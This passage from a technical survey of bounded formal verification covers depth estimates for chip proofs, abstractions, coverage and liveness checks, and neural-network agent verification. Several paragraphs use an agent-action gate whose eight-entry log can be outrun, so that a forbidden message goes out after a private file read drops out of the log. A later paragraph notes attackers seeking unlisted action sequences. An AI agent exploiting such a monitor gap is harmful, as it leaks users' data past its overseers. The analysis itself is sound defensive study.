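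The engineer next examines the queues, counters, memories, state machines and linked lists inside the block, using cover properties to find out how long it takes to fill each queue, write to each memory address or pass through all the states of a state machine. This also shows which structures will make the proof too deep.

The third estimate comes from a list of corner cases, such as the receiving side running out of room, so that requests back up and fill the input queue. Kim and colleagues warn against including coincidences that don't matter to the design. If a queue filling up has nothing to do with a counter returning to zero, waiting for both to happen in the same cycle only increases the target depth.

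In a follow-up, *Oski on how to do signoff with bounded (incomplete) formal proofs*, Singhal (2015) explains that the target depth is the largest of the estimates. If the estimates are 13 cycles from latency, 21 from the internal structures and 18 from the corner cases, the target is 21 cycles. He reports that required depths usually fall between 10 and 50 cycles, although one customer's design needed 200.

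The other steps test this target while the proofs are running. In one of them, coverage, a tool reports which lines of code, conditions and individual signals in the design the solver can exercise within the proved depth. If the solver can't reach a line, either the line needs more cycles or the engineer has ruled out too many inputs.

Engineers also count how many counterexamples they find at each length during a project, whether these come from bugs in the design or mistakes in their own rules. If the failures cluster around one length and a proof several cycles deeper finds no more, Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the deeper bound is enough. They give a case in which this inference fails. One of several units competing for a resource can make requests only in cycles that are multiples of 4, so the first failure it causes might come 8 cycles after the first failure seen so far.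 A proof that extends only 7 cycles past that earlier failure would miss it.

Finally, engineers keep looking for evidence that the target depth is wrong. Simulation of the larger chip continues alongside the proofs, and if it exposes a bug inside the block, engineers try to reproduce it in the formal set-up. They also run hybrid searches, which start the solver from states deep in a run instead of from reset. *Formal Verification (FV) in Chip Design* (Singhal, 2025), a lecture that teaches much the same method, adds a check in which engineers plant faults to see whether the rules catch them.

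### The OpenSPARC crossbar

The first design that Kim and colleagues worked through is the crossbar of OpenSPARC T1, the open-source version of an eight-core Sun Microsystems processor. The crossbar is the switch that connects the cores to four banks of cache memory, a floating-point unit and the input/output bridge. It has 22,174 lines of code and over 30,000 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. The main rule is that whenever the crossbar marks output data as ready, the data must match what came in.

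All the traffic can converge on one destination. Each destination has a queue with 16 places, two for each of the eight cores, and two more storage stages at the exit bring the total to 18.

| What the proof has to include | Cycles |
| --- | --- |
| One packet reaches an output | 4 |
| A request made of two packets reaches an output | 5 |
| All 18 storage places come into use | 21 |
| The same, with two-packet requests and stalls | 23 |
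| One cycle of safety margin | 24 |

The figure of 21 cycles is 4 for the first request plus one for each of 17 more. Accounting for two situations the calculation had left out, two-packet requests and stalls, added two cycles, for a total of 23. Coverage, measured by whether each signal had switched value, then reached 100% at cycle 21. That is consistent with a target of 24, but it would be equally consistent with a target of 21, so it doesn't show whether the two added cycles were needed.

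The tool needed 2,008 seconds to cover 12 cycles and 9,112 to cover 13, and it reached the eight-hour limit before covering 14. Kim and colleagues extrapolated from the running times that 24 cycles would take 991 days. This rough estimate may be low, because it implies that each cycle after the thirteenth multiplies the time by about 2.3, whereas each of the last two measured cycles multiplied it by about 4.5. At the measured rate, 24 cycles would take thousands of years. A faster computer wouldn't have been enough in either case.

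### Making the design shallower

Instead, the engineers changed the model. An abstraction is sound if it allows everything the original design can do, and possibly more. If a sound abstraction has no counterexample of k or fewer cycles, neither does the original. The extra behaviour can cause false failures, which an engineer has to recognise by reading the trace.

The data-width abstraction narrows the buses that carry data. The queue is as long as before, so the required depth is still 24, but each cycle adds fewer variables to the formula. The time to check 13 cycles fell from 9,112 seconds to 841, and the tool reached 16 cycles within the eight-hour limit.

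A narrower bus has less behaviour than a wide one, so narrowing the bus needs its own justification. The usual one is data independence. If a design only moves data and never uses the contents to decide where or when a packet goes, a few data values are enough to check that everything arrives intact. But there could still be a fault on one of the wires the engineers removed. Aggarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the solver pick any one port, byte and bit to watch, and keeping that choice fixed for the whole trace. A proof then covers every choice. They applied this to a block of a network switch with over a million flip-flops. Its largest memory held 917,504 bits that could affect the main rule, and their model of that memory held 16 bits.

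They also avoided storing the expected data. The watched bit has to arrive as a string of 0s of any length, then two 1s, then 0s forever. If the block loses one of the marked items, a 1 comes out alone. If it duplicates one, three 1s come out, and if it swaps one with an unmarked neighbour, a 0 separates the two 1s. Since the solver can place the 1s anywhere in the stream, the proof covers every item.

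The second abstraction for the crossbar changed the starting values of the counters that run the queues. One counter gives the place where the next packet goes in, and the other gives the place where the next one comes out. Both normally start at 0 and go up by one for each packet, so the last place in a queue is used only after many requests. Kim and colleagues let the counters start at any value, as long as it was the same for both.

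This is sound because the real starting point, with both counters at 0, is one of the starts that the model allows, so every trace of the real crossbar is also a trace of the model. The counters have to start equal to prevent false failures. After a reset, equal counters mean an empty queue, whichever place they point to, and the real crossbar reaches the same state once some packets have gone in and come out. Unequal counters would describe a queue holding packets that nobody had sent. Tech Design Forums' *Exploiting the power of reset in formal verification* describes the same technique for a circuit that takes requests in turn. The engineer doesn't fix which request it served last, so a single proof covers every legal value.

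The technique also works on the gate with the eight-entry log, which lets a forbidden message out at action 10. If the engineer adds starting states in which the agent has already read a private file and that read is still in the log, the solver finds a failure in two actions. When the read is in the oldest entry, the first action pushes it out of the log and the second sends the message. The agent can really reach all of these added states. A 999-entry log also fails in two actions, whereas a check from the normal start finds the failure only at action 1,001.

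With both abstractions, the required depth of the crossbar proof fell from 24 cycles to 9, which the tool covered in 149 seconds. Kim and colleagues call this a 600,000-fold speed-up over the estimated 991 days.

The results table labels the nine-cycle result a "full proof", meaning it reached the required depth. The proof establishes less than that label suggests. Nine cycles in the abstract model cover the first nine cycles of the real crossbar, and nine cycles from any later moment when the queues are empty and everything except the counters is as it was after reset. They don't cover cycle 15 of a run in which the queues have been filling since the start. The claim that 9 cycles can replace 24 rests on the engineers' view that the counters were what made the design deep. Coverage reached 100% at cycle 6 in the abstract model, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it.

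Abstractions can also fail without anyone noticing. Anand, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *"Bounded Proof" Sign-off with Formal Coverage*, used free-starting queue counters on a packet-processing design at Intel. They had calculated a required depth of 22 cycles and reached 28, but coverage was only 99%. They investigated the missing 1% and found that an internal reset was returning the counters to 0 in the second cycle, which undid the abstraction. The depth calculation could not have revealed this error. After they fixed it, coverage reached 100%.

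The same team also shortened a queue from 16 places to 4. The shorter queue cannot hold a fifth packet, so the smaller model lacks behaviour that the real design has, and a proof about it doesn't automatically apply to the real design. Saxena, Baviskar and Goel (2025), in *Solving Formal Complexity for Linked List Hardware Designs*, warn about shrinking a design this way because the engineer has to show separately that the result carries over.

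An abstraction can also allow behavior that the real design doesn't. Saxena and colleagues verified a design at Marvell that keeps 1,024 linked lists in a shared pool of 2,048 memory places. They wanted to follow one list, chosen by the solver, and let the memory return arbitrary values for all the others. But the solver could then make another list release a place that belonged to the followed list. The place went back into the pool and on to the other list, so two lists shared it and the data became corrupted. They fixed this by recording which places the followed list owned and forbidding the memory from returning them for other lists.

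### One tag out of a thousand

A tag allocator is an example of a whole component that designers can abstract. It assigns numbered tags to outgoing requests so that replies can be matched to them, and when it runs out, requests have to wait. In one design that Kim and colleagues describe, the solver could reach this situation only after 1,024 cycles, which is far too deep for any tool.

They replaced the allocator with a model that follows one tag, chosen by the solver. The model has only two states, according to whether the allocator currently holds that tag. It follows three rules:

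- One cycle after a request, the allocator either grants a tag or reports that it is empty.
- While it holds the watched tag, it doesn't report that it is empty.
- While it doesn't hold the watched tag, it doesn't grant it.

Once the model has handed out the watched tag, it can signal that it is empty, even though the real allocator might have a thousand tags left. The rest of the design can therefore run out of tags within a few cycles instead of after 1,024.

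The proof now depends on the real allocator obeying the three rules, so the engineers prove those rules separately, on the allocator alone. For that proof they assume that the surrounding design behaves properly, for example that it doesn't return a tag the allocator already holds. They check this assumption in the main proof. Singhal notes that the separate proof may still need to cover many cycles, but the solver can do this because the circuit is tiny.

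### A network on a chip

The second design is a commercial network that carries requests between the parts of a chip. Kim and colleagues verified its smallest version, which had about 20,000 flip-flops and connected two components that issue requests to two that answer them. The network used a modified form of AXI4, a standard protocol for such traffic. The modified protocol allowed sequences that the standard forbids, which made the network faster but added corner cases. The goal was to show that no combination of inputs could make the network deadlock.

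The engineers concluded that the requesting components could never contribute to a deadlock and left them out. They split the verification of the rest into three proofs, so that one could assume what another established. The proof they describe in detail covers the 2,104 flip-flops of the central part, which routes requests and decides between competing ones.

The latency-based estimate of the required depth was 3 cycles. Filling the queues and emptying the counters took 13 cycles, and reaching the deepest corner case created by the modified protocol took 29. Coverage reached 100% at cycle 20. While the engineers were developing the rule, one counterexample appeared at cycle 17, eleven at cycle 18 and one at cycle 19, and none appeared later. The tool then proved the rule up to cycle 31 in 12 hours, exceeding the target of 29.

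Coverage and the counterexample lengths would both have allowed the engineers to stop soon after cycle 20. The target was 29 only because someone had listed the situations that the protocol change made possible and measured how long each took to reach. If that list had been incomplete, neither coverage nor the counterexample lengths would have revealed the omission.

AXI4 allows up to 256 data transfers in one burst. A model that enforced this limit would need to count transfers, and the longest legal burst would take about 256 cycles to observe. Kim and colleagues instead let a burst contain any number of transfers. This is sound for the same reason as the free-starting counters. The model still allows every legal burst, so a proof for all inputs covers them too. Allowing longer bursts causes no false failures because the central part doesn't count transfers. It passes on whatever arrives,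 so its output respects the limit exactly when its input does.

A proof of 31 cycles still contains no complete burst of 256 transfers, since one channel carries at most one transfer per cycle. The engineers concluded that bursts of this length need no separate check because, as they read the design, nothing in it depends on the number 256. A hidden transfer counter in the network would make that reading wrong, and removing the limit from the inputs would not expose the counter within 31 cycles.

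### Whether a bounded proof can equal a full one

Kim and colleagues claim that if all the interesting behaviour of a design occurs within N cycles, a bounded proof of N cycles is "no less useful than an unbounded proof". Singhal was still teaching this in 2025. The claim is true if "interesting" behaviour includes every state from which a failure can follow, because N is then a completeness threshold. The slides for both talks list as a premise a depth "that will not miss any RTL bug" (RTL is the code that describes the circuit). The guarantee therefore depends on whether the six steps find such a depth, and parts of those steps rely on judgement.

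| Step | What the tool establishes | What the engineer decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latency | Fewest cycles from input to output | How much to add for set-up and long packets |
| Queues and counters | Fewest cycles to fill or exhaust each one | Which structures matter |
| Corner cases | Fewest cycles to reach each case on the list | What goes on the list |
| Coverage | Which parts of the code the proof can exercise | Whether the unreached parts matter |
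| Counterexample lengths | No failure up to the proved depth | Whether deeper failures are likely |
| Safety nets | A failure, if the search finds one | How long to search |

The middle column contains mathematical results and measurements, which hold if the tools work correctly. But a cover property shows only that a named situation can occur within some number of cycles, not that the list of situations is complete. It also gives only the first time the situation can occur. A queue may first be full at cycle 21, but it may take until cycle 40 to be full while the arbiter, the circuit that chooses between requests, is in an unusual state.

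Suppose an engineer applies the method to the gate with the eight-entry log. Filling the log takes 8 actions, and a safety margin of 1 gives a required depth of 9. The nine-action proof succeeds. Coverage is also complete, because every log entry has switched on and off in some run and the gate has both allowed and blocked a send. Yet the gate fails at action 10. Finding this failure depends on the engineer also thinking of the case where a read drops out of the log. That case takes 9 actions, so the margin raises the required depth to 10, and the check at that depth finds the failure.

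Published designs show the same weakness in coverage. In the switch block that Aggarwal and colleagues verified, all the conditions and 96.5% of the lines were covered by cycle 7. The engineers needed 63 cycles to see the largest queue fill up, and line coverage by then was 99.7%. They also point out that coverage doesn't measure whether the set of rules is complete. Every line of a design can be covered even when no rule checks a particular output.

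Kim and colleagues call many of their steps "subjective in nature" and accept that manual analysis may set the target too low. This happened in one project, where a simulation trace revealed a condition inside the design that they had overlooked, and they had to redo their depth analysis. *The Importance of Complete Signoff Methodology for Formal Verification* reports that engineers on another project found bugs beyond a depth that had already been approved. Kim and colleagues also say that the method has led to working silicon on many designs, but they don't say how many, or how many bugs other methods later found. This makes the method's record hard to judge, particularly because Oski sold this kind of verification.

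*The Process and Proof for Formal Sign-off* (Tripathi, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) describes a public challenge that Oski ran at a design conference in 2015, where visitors could insert bugs into a switch with eight inputs and eight outputs. The engineers had set the required depth at 13 cycles beforehand. The formal set-up caught all 73 bugs that they counted as functional, such as crossed connections and inverted outputs. This is good evidence that the rules were thorough, but weaker evidence that 13 cycles was deep enough, because many bugs of this kind show up after a few cycles.

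Two other changes went undetected. One was a harmless optimisation. The other added a counter that suppressed a grant signal when it reached 123,456,789,101,213. Tripathi and colleagues labelled it a "non-bug" because its author had designed it to escape the method and it was not a naturally occurring mistake. They acknowledge that detecting it required a deeper proof than the tool could reach without abstractions. On a chip running at a billion cycles per second, the counter would suppress the signal after about 34 hours.

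A company may reasonably exclude sabotage when its own engineers write the design. That exclusion is harder to justify for an agent that reads web pages written by strangers, because an attacker can look for sequences of actions that nobody listed.

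## How deep hardware proofs reach and what was found beyond them

### Depths that solvers reach

Solvers can often cover the 10 to 50 cycles that most chip proofs need, even on a large design. In their 2003 survey, Biere and colleagues reported that bounded model checking usually outperformed the older method based on binary decision diagrams up to about 60 to 80 cycles. The company results they gathered show that the reachable depth depends a great deal on the circuit. Compaq's engineers, looking for bugs in the memory system of an Alpha processor, solved problems with bounds from 25 to 144 cycles, taking three hours at 144. Intel's solver, on its default settings, took a little over three minutes for a circuit at 37 cycles but got no answer for others at 40, 41 and 60.

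Faster solvers can add little depth. IBM tried several on 13 designs with known bugs. GRASP, the leading solver until 2001, failed on five, while its successor Chaff solved all 13, each within 381 seconds. Biere and colleagues estimate that Chaff was almost ten times faster than earlier solvers on average. But running time grew so quickly with depth on the OpenSPARC crossbar that a solver ten times faster would get only one or two cycles further.

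More recent industrial figures fall in the same range. The second Intel design that Anand and colleagues describe writes packets into a memory with 80 places and reads them out again. It must never write to a place twice without reading it in between. Checking this required a depth of 64 cycles: 40 to fill the memory at two packets per cycle, 23 for a packet to get through the whole module, and one for safety. The tool reached 80 cycles after 12 hours, but only because the engineers had taken the memories and arbiters out of the model, verified them separately, and let the addresses start anywhere.

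*Toward Exhaustive Sequential Redundancy Removal* (Dureja, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) reports bounded checks at IBM on a related task, finding pairs of gates that always carry the same value so that one can be removed. The paper's plots of the depth reached end at 45 steps. The checks stopped after 30 minutes, or sooner if five more steps found nothing new, so 45 steps isn't an upper limit. Part of the improvement came from giving the solver a small budget for every question first and a larger one later, so that a few hard questions didn't delay the rest. On industrial designs, this took the checks 30% deeper on average.

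The Hardware Model Checking Competition (HWMCC), where research groups run their tools on a common set of problems, used to measure depth directly. According to *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025), it ran a "deep bound" track from 2012 to 2015 and again in 2017, because industry commonly relies on deep but incomplete checks. Oski sponsored the track when it began (Biere, *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2015*, 2015). In 2017 HWMCC still expected entrants to print the bounds they had reached, but by 2025 the organisers listed the track only among those of earlier years.

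The competition now counts solved problems, meaning those for which a tool finds a counterexample or an unbounded proof. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that the best tool, given an hour and 16 processor cores per problem, found 99 counterexamples and 175 unbounded proofs on 330 circuit-level safety problems, leaving 56 (17%) unsolved. The set was fairly hard, because the organisers had already removed problems that every entrant could solve in ten seconds. For many designs, then, a tool can find an invariant by itself, so nobody needs to decide what depth is enough.

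Since 2024 the organisers have also required evidence for each answer. For a safe design, the evidence is a second circuit, called a certificate, that contains an inductive invariant. A separate program checks these certificates, and in 2025 it rejected 9 of 992. A rejected certificate gives no independent reason to believe the tool's answer, though the answer may still be correct.

### Bugs just past an approved depth

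*The Importance of Complete Signoff Methodology for Formal Verification*, by engineers at Synopsys, which sells verification tools, describes a proof depth that was approved too early. The design was a branch prediction unit, the part of a processor that guesses which way a program will go before the processor has worked it out. It had already been simulated extensively. A first team then wrote 141 rules for it, and more than 80% of them got only bounded results. After studying the design and talking to the people who had built it, the team judged that 15 cycles was deep enough. The designers reviewed the rules and results, and everyone considered the work finished.

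The Synopsys engineers estimated the depth again without relying on judgement. They generated cover properties across the design and had a solver find the shortest trace to each, which showed that 15 cycles was too few. To get deeper, they tried other solving algorithms and let some internal signals take any value. Of the 141 rules, 33 then failed at depths between 16 and 20 cycles. The engineers identified four bugs, all of which caused wrong predictions. Freeing signals in this way can also produce false failures, and the paper has no breakdown of the 33, so the count of four bugs is more reliable.

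The paper is inconsistent about what exposed the bugs. According to its description of the method, some assumptions about the inputs were too strict, and bugs appeared once the engineers removed them. According to its results section, there were no such assumptions, and all four bugs were found by searching deeper. Either way, the first team's approval was wrong, but it's less certain that insufficient depth was the only reason.

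The engineers also looked for parts of the design that the rules didn't test at any depth. About 13% of the logic had no connection to any rule. They then planted 2,150 faults, and about 30% made no rule fail. They closed the gaps with eight new rules. A rule can involve a piece of logic and still barely test it. In a small example from the paper, the rule is that a queue's counter must not change when nothing enters or leaves the queue. If someone swaps the plus and minus signs in the counter, the rule still holds at any depth, because it applies only to cycles in which the counter should stay the same.

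Coverage inside a bound is most useful when it is incomplete. On Intel's memory design, the 80 cycles reached 3,547 of 3,573 coverage points. The tool found that four of the remaining points were reachable only after cycle 80, and it couldn't determine whether the other 22 were reachable. The calculation that gave 64 cycles hadn't predicted any behaviour that deep. The engineers examined the four points, decided that they belonged to logic this rule wasn't meant to test, and approved the result.

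Complete coverage can still miss deep behaviour, as it did for the gate with the eight-entry log. Dureja and colleagues give a more extreme example, a 64-bit linear-feedback shift register, a circuit that steps through a very long, random-looking sequence of values. Each of its bits may switch early on, so a measure that counts switching signals soon reaches full coverage. But if other logic depends on one particular value, the register can take up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 steps to reach it, or more than 580 years at a billion steps per second.

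### Searching from a state deep in a run

A bounded check can get past its depth limit by starting from a state other than reset. Simulation takes little compute per step and can run for thousands of steps, so it can bring a design to a state too deep for a bounded check from reset. The solver then searches every possible continuation from that state for a few dozen steps. Any failure it finds is real in the model, because the simulated run followed by the solver's trace is a single run from reset.

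Dureja and colleagues call this seeded bounded model checking. They tested it on their pairs of gates, starting from states in which heavier algorithms had just shown that some pair differed. On public designs, the seeded searches disproved 39% more pairs than the heavier algorithms did, in less than 3% of the time. The heavier algorithms' traces were still more useful overall, since simulating them led to 2.18 times as many corrections to the list of suspected pairs. The targets were wrong guesses that two gates were equal, which a tool produces by the million, so the gain for real design bugs could be quite different.

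Starting a seeded search exactly at the interesting state may be too late, because the earlier inputs are already fixed and may keep the unusual situation from spreading to neighbouring logic. It often helps to start several steps earlier. Seeding also does little for large counters, whose failures may need traces of billions of steps. When a seeded search finds nothing, the result covers only the continuations of the state it started from.

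### Two ways to check a processor

The solver can also start from any state, including ones that no simulation has visited. The inductive step in k-induction does this, and it can cover a processor's whole lifetime with a proof no longer than a check of its first moments. The designer of the ZipCPU processor has tried both approaches and compares them on the ZipCPU blog.

The first approach, used by riscv-formal, a public set of rules for RISC-V processors, treats the processor as a black box. Engineers add a little circuitry that reports, for each finished instruction, which registers it read, what they contained and what it wrote. To check addition, the solver lets the processor do anything for N − 1 cycles after reset and requires an addition in cycle N. It then compares the report with what an addition should do.

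The ZipCPU designer applied these rules to Ri5cy, a processor from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna, and found six bugs in the first 12 steps, which was as far as the solver could get. None was major, and most concerned the decoding of hints, instructions that only advise the processor. With rules about bus traffic alone, the solver reached about 20 steps on a Western Digital processor and 14 on a crossbar. A crossbar has to count the requests still awaiting a response and must never let that count overflow. Fourteen steps is short for checking this, since a four-bit counter that rises by at most one per step, for example, can't overflow in that time.

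The ZipCPU has an unbounded proof that needs between 8 and 18 steps, depending on how the processor is configured. The designer reports that this proof takes about as much computing effort as the bounded checks, but the two differ in how much the engineer has to know about the design.

A simple bus rule shows why. A device must not send a response unless a request is waiting for one. To check this, the engineer adds a counter f for unanswered requests and requires f to be above zero whenever a response goes out. Starting from reset, the counter and the device always agree. Starting from an arbitrary state, the solver can choose f = 0 and a device that is already holding a response, then have the device send it at the last step. As with the flag gate, more steps don't help, because the device can hold the response for as long as the proof lasts.

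The remedy is again an invariant, and this one depends on the inside of the device:

- One of Xilinx's example devices answers every write at once and stores at most one response, so f is 1 if a response is waiting and 0 otherwise.
- The ZipCPU designer's own device has an extra buffer that can hold one request, so f is the number of waiting responses plus the number of requests in the buffer.
- In the designer's crossbar, the count at each requesting end has to match the count at the answering end, after allowing for everything in the input buffers, in the address decoder and on its way back.

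If the engineer forgets one of these storage places, the induction fails even on a correct design. With all of them included, the crossbar proof takes four steps.

The processor proof works on the same principle. A second decoder, used only for verification, decodes the instruction at each stage of the pipeline, and rules require the processor's own signals to agree with it. These rules exclude starting states in which, for example, the instruction is an addition but the processor is handling it as a memory access. The proof then needs to cover only about as many clock cycles as one instruction takes to pass through the pipeline.

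ZipCPU's *Just how long does a formal proof take to finish?* covers nearly 900 completed proofs, 95% of which took less than ten minutes. The designer usually started at a depth of 20 steps and, once an induction succeeded, set the depth to what it had needed. A memory controller needed 40 steps, a serial port receiver 110, and some versions of a flash memory controller up to 610. The receiver's proof is deep because checking its clock at every step would require multiplication, which solvers handle badly. The designer instead checked the clock only at the end of each transmitted bit, so the induction had to span at least one bit. The depth of an induction therefore depends on how much the invariant constrains the current state, and a deep induction is not a sign of bugs that take many steps to appear.

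This is one engineer's experience, mostly with small designs that the engineer had built. The engineer argues that designers should write these rules themselves, since a separate verification team would have to reverse-engineer the design to learn where a request can be held. Tools that search for invariants automatically can sometimes remove the need to write the rules by hand, as the competition results show, but the engineer found that they work poorly on complex designs and give little indication why.

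Both approaches also missed deadlocks. An engineer at the verification firm Axiomise later found one in Ri5cy's two sibling processors, which the designer had not examined. The designer points out that 12 steps would have been a short time to find one in Ri5cy. The ZipCPU also had a deadlock, which was found long after its unbounded proof.

### Starvation in a cache

A stopped processor violates no safety property, so detecting a deadlock requires a liveness property or a deadline. Sharma and Narisetty's *Liveness Assume-Guarantee Proof Schema* describes a liveness check on the arbiters in the last-level cache of Qualcomm's Nuvia processors, each of which chooses among more than 40 requests. The check found six problems in designs that had already passed simulation.

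The rule is that every request eventually gets a grant. A deadline in cycles may not work here, because the arbiter may have to wait for another part of the chip to free some space, and there may be no limit on how long that takes. Sharma and Narisetty count events instead of cycles, where an event is some sign of progress, such as the arbiter picking any request from the same source. They then prove two things:

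1. While a request is waiting, at most k events occur before its grant.
2. While a request is waiting, another event always follows eventually.

If a request waited forever, the second statement would imply more than k events, which contradicts the first. The first statement is a safety property, which solvers handle much better than liveness properties, and time spent waiting for space no longer counts against the deadline. The second is still a liveness property, but it involves less of the circuit, and engineers can keep splitting it the same way until the remaining part is easy to prove.

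One of the six problems was a request that could wait forever because of two reasonable rules. After one of a source's requests wins, all requests from that source sit out the next three cycles. And two requests for the same memory bank can't win in consecutive cycles. Suppose source 0 has a request waiting for bank 2:

| Cycle | What wins | Why the waiting request can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Another request from source 0, for a different bank | Bank 2 was in use the cycle before |
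| 2 and 3 | Anything from other sources | Source 0 is sitting out |
| 4 | A request from source 1, for bank 2 | Source 0 is sitting out |

Cycle 5 is the same as cycle 1, so the four-cycle pattern can repeat forever. A bounded check of the ordinary safety rules would still pass at any depth, because every grant in the pattern is legal.

Another problem was a deadlock in a newer version of the design, caused by a mechanism meant to prevent starvation. When a request has waited too long, the mechanism blocks all others from the same source until that request is selected. If the starved request has low priority, the mechanism can block a high-priority request that the source needs before it can finish the low-priority one, and neither ever proceeds.

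Sharma and Narisetty present their method as a way to explore deep states. Counting events lets k stay small while the number of cycles grows, but if the solver can't prove the first statement outright, it reaches no more cycles than it would without the method.

### Whether most bugs are shallow

The company results in the 2003 survey provide some data for testing the belief that most bugs show up within a few steps. They list a bound for each problem, and for a known bug this would normally be the length of the shortest counterexample.

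| Company | Problems | Range of bounds | Median | Above 20 | Above 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 13 | 5 to 38 | 22 | 7 | 0 |
| Intel | 17 | 5 to 60 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Compaq | 8 | 25 to 144 | 45.5 | 8 | 4 |

If these are counterexample lengths, a check of 20 cycles would have missed 21 of the 38 bugs, and a check of 40 would have missed 6. That gives the belief some support if "shallow" means 40 cycles and very little if it means 20. But the companies chose these problems to compare tools, so a bug at cycle 500 was unlikely to be included. The length also depends on the model, since an abstraction such as free-starting counters can make the same bug appear much earlier.

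Someone about to approve a design needs to know how deep the remaining bugs are likely to be, rather than how deep bugs are overall. Once a proof has covered 20 cycles, every remaining bug is deeper than that. Of the 21 problems in the table with bounds above 20, 15 have bounds of 40 or below. The branch prediction unit fits this pattern, with failures starting one cycle past the approved depth. The Synopsys engineers mention no failures beyond cycle 20, but either there were none or they hadn't searched much further.

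The competition could now supply better data from the lengths of its counterexample traces. Its 2025 entrants submitted 833 traces on the circuit-level problems, often several for the same problem, but the published results give only how many were valid. The sample would probably overrepresent long traces, since the organisers removed the problems that every tool solved in ten seconds, and bugs a few steps from reset are usually among the quickest to find.

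## Proofs and experiments on small neural-network agents

A chip's state is made of bits, and engineers write every rule that changes them. The state of an agent driven by a neural network usually includes real numbers, such as an angle or a speed, so the system has infinitely many states, and training produces the rule that picks the agent's actions. Bounded proofs can still cover such an agent if the network is small. Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London and his co-authors developed the method between 2018 and 2025, first for a single network without memory and eventually for several networks with memory.

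### A network in a closed loop

Early work on verifying neural networks considered one decision at a time, checking whether inputs in one range could produce outputs in another. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) study a network that acts repeatedly in an environment. The agent is a trained network with fixed weights that takes the environment's state and returns an action. A transition function takes the state and the action and returns the next state, which the network receives at the following step. They check whether any allowed starting state leads to a bad state within n steps.

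Their test case was a pendulum that the agent has to balance upright by applying a torque between −2 and 2. Each step lasts a twentieth of a second. With angles in radians, measured from the vertical, the physics comes down to two updates:

> new speed = speed + 0.75 × sin(angle) + 0.15 × torque
>
> new angle = angle + new speed / 20

The network's units are ReLUs (rectified linear units). Each computes y = max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of outputs from the layer before, plus a constant. Solvers for linear constraints can't handle a maximum directly, but they can if each unit gets an extra variable δ that has to be 0 or 1. Suppose x always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The constraints are

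> y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·δ,  y ≤ x − l·(1 − δ)

Take l = −3 and u = 5. If x = 2, setting δ = 0 would require y to be at most 0 and at least 2, which is impossible. So δ = 1, and y must be 2. If x = −1, setting δ = 1 would require y to be at most −1 and at least 0, so δ = 0 and y = 0. The four constraints therefore reproduce the unit exactly. A problem that mixes real variables, whole-number variables and linear constraints is a mixed-integer linear program, and commercial solvers for such problems have existed for decades.

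To cover n steps, the tool writes a program with n copies of the network's constraints and n copies of the environment's, making the result of each step the input to the next. It then adds constraints for the starting states and the bad states. This is the same construction as the k-step formula for circuits, with linear constraints in place of logic. Any solution to the program is a counterexample. The sine in the physics isn't piecewise linear, so Akintunde and colleagues trained more small ReLU networks to approximate it and added those to the program.

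| Pendulum program | 1 step | 8 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constraints | 1,214 | about 9,700 |
| Variables | 975 | about 7,800 |
| Variables that must be 0 or 1 | 246 | about 1,970 |
| Solving time | 0.06 seconds | 77 to 150 seconds |

The program grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the solving time grows more than a thousandfold. The pendulum started leaning up to 2.8 degrees to the right, possibly still falling that way. The tool checked whether the pendulum could still lean right by more than a given angle after n steps. For n = 2 and an angle of 1.8 degrees it could, because the agent pushed the correct way but didn't have enough time. With enough steps, the solver proved that it couldn't, and smaller angles took more steps.

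In a one-step check, the solver proved that the pendulum's speed stayed within the limit when it was falling to the right. When it was falling to the left, the solver found a counterexample in which the agent applied a very small negative torque, which made the fall worse. The published counterexample starts at an angle of −0.049, which is outside the paper's stated range of starting angles for this check, −π/8 to −π/16 (about −0.39 to −0.20). One of the two must be wrong, so the difference between left and right is certain only for whatever range the tool actually used.

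### Why a time limit makes the question answerable

Without a bound on the number of steps, no algorithm can answer such questions for every system of this kind. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* by building a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, inside the loop. A Turing machine works on a tape of symbols, and two real numbers are enough to store the tape, one for the part left of the machine's head and one for the part right of it.

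If the symbols to the right of the head are 2, 0 and 1, the system stores them as 0.201. It finds the next symbol by checking which range the number falls in. To move the head past that symbol, it multiplies the number by ten and subtracts the digit, which gives 10 × 0.201 − 2 = 0.01, and it puts the 2 at the front of the other number by adding 2 and dividing by ten. These operations are linear within each range, so a ReLU network, which computes a function made of straight pieces, can do them. Either the agent's network or the environment can run the machine. The system reaches its "accept" state exactly if the machine stops, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it stops.

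The proof needs numbers with unlimited digits. A real controller stores its state in a fixed number of bits, so in principle it is a finite system with a completeness threshold. This helps very little, because three 64-bit numbers have 2¹⁹² possible combinations of values and the proof offers no usable shortcut.

With a limit of k steps, the program has a fixed number of ReLU units, each either on (y = x) or off (y = 0). For each on/off pattern, the whole run is a linear function of the starting state. An algorithm can therefore use a list of linear inequalities to decide in finite time whether any allowed start with that pattern leads to a bad state, even though there are infinitely many starts. The eight-step pendulum program has about 2¹⁹⁶⁸ patterns, a finite number with 593 digits. Without a step limit, the number of patterns is unbounded.

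The same paper also analyzed the computational complexity of bounded verification. Its environments can respond to an action in several ways, so runs branch, and its rules can apply to every branch or to some branch. For a plain safety rule ("on every branch, nothing bad happens within k steps"), the problem is coNP-complete. A counterexample is just one start and one branch, which is quick to check, but every known method of showing that none exists can take exponential time.

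Rules that mix "every" and "some" are harder to check, for example "whatever happens in the first second, some outcome of the next second is safe". Refuting such a rule may require a whole tree of branches instead of a single one. If the environment has b possible responses, the program can need bᵏ copies of the last step. Akintunde and colleagues showed that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They also showed that it is in coNEXPTIME, the class in which a counterexample may be exponentially large and take exponential time to check.

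### Collision advice for aircraft

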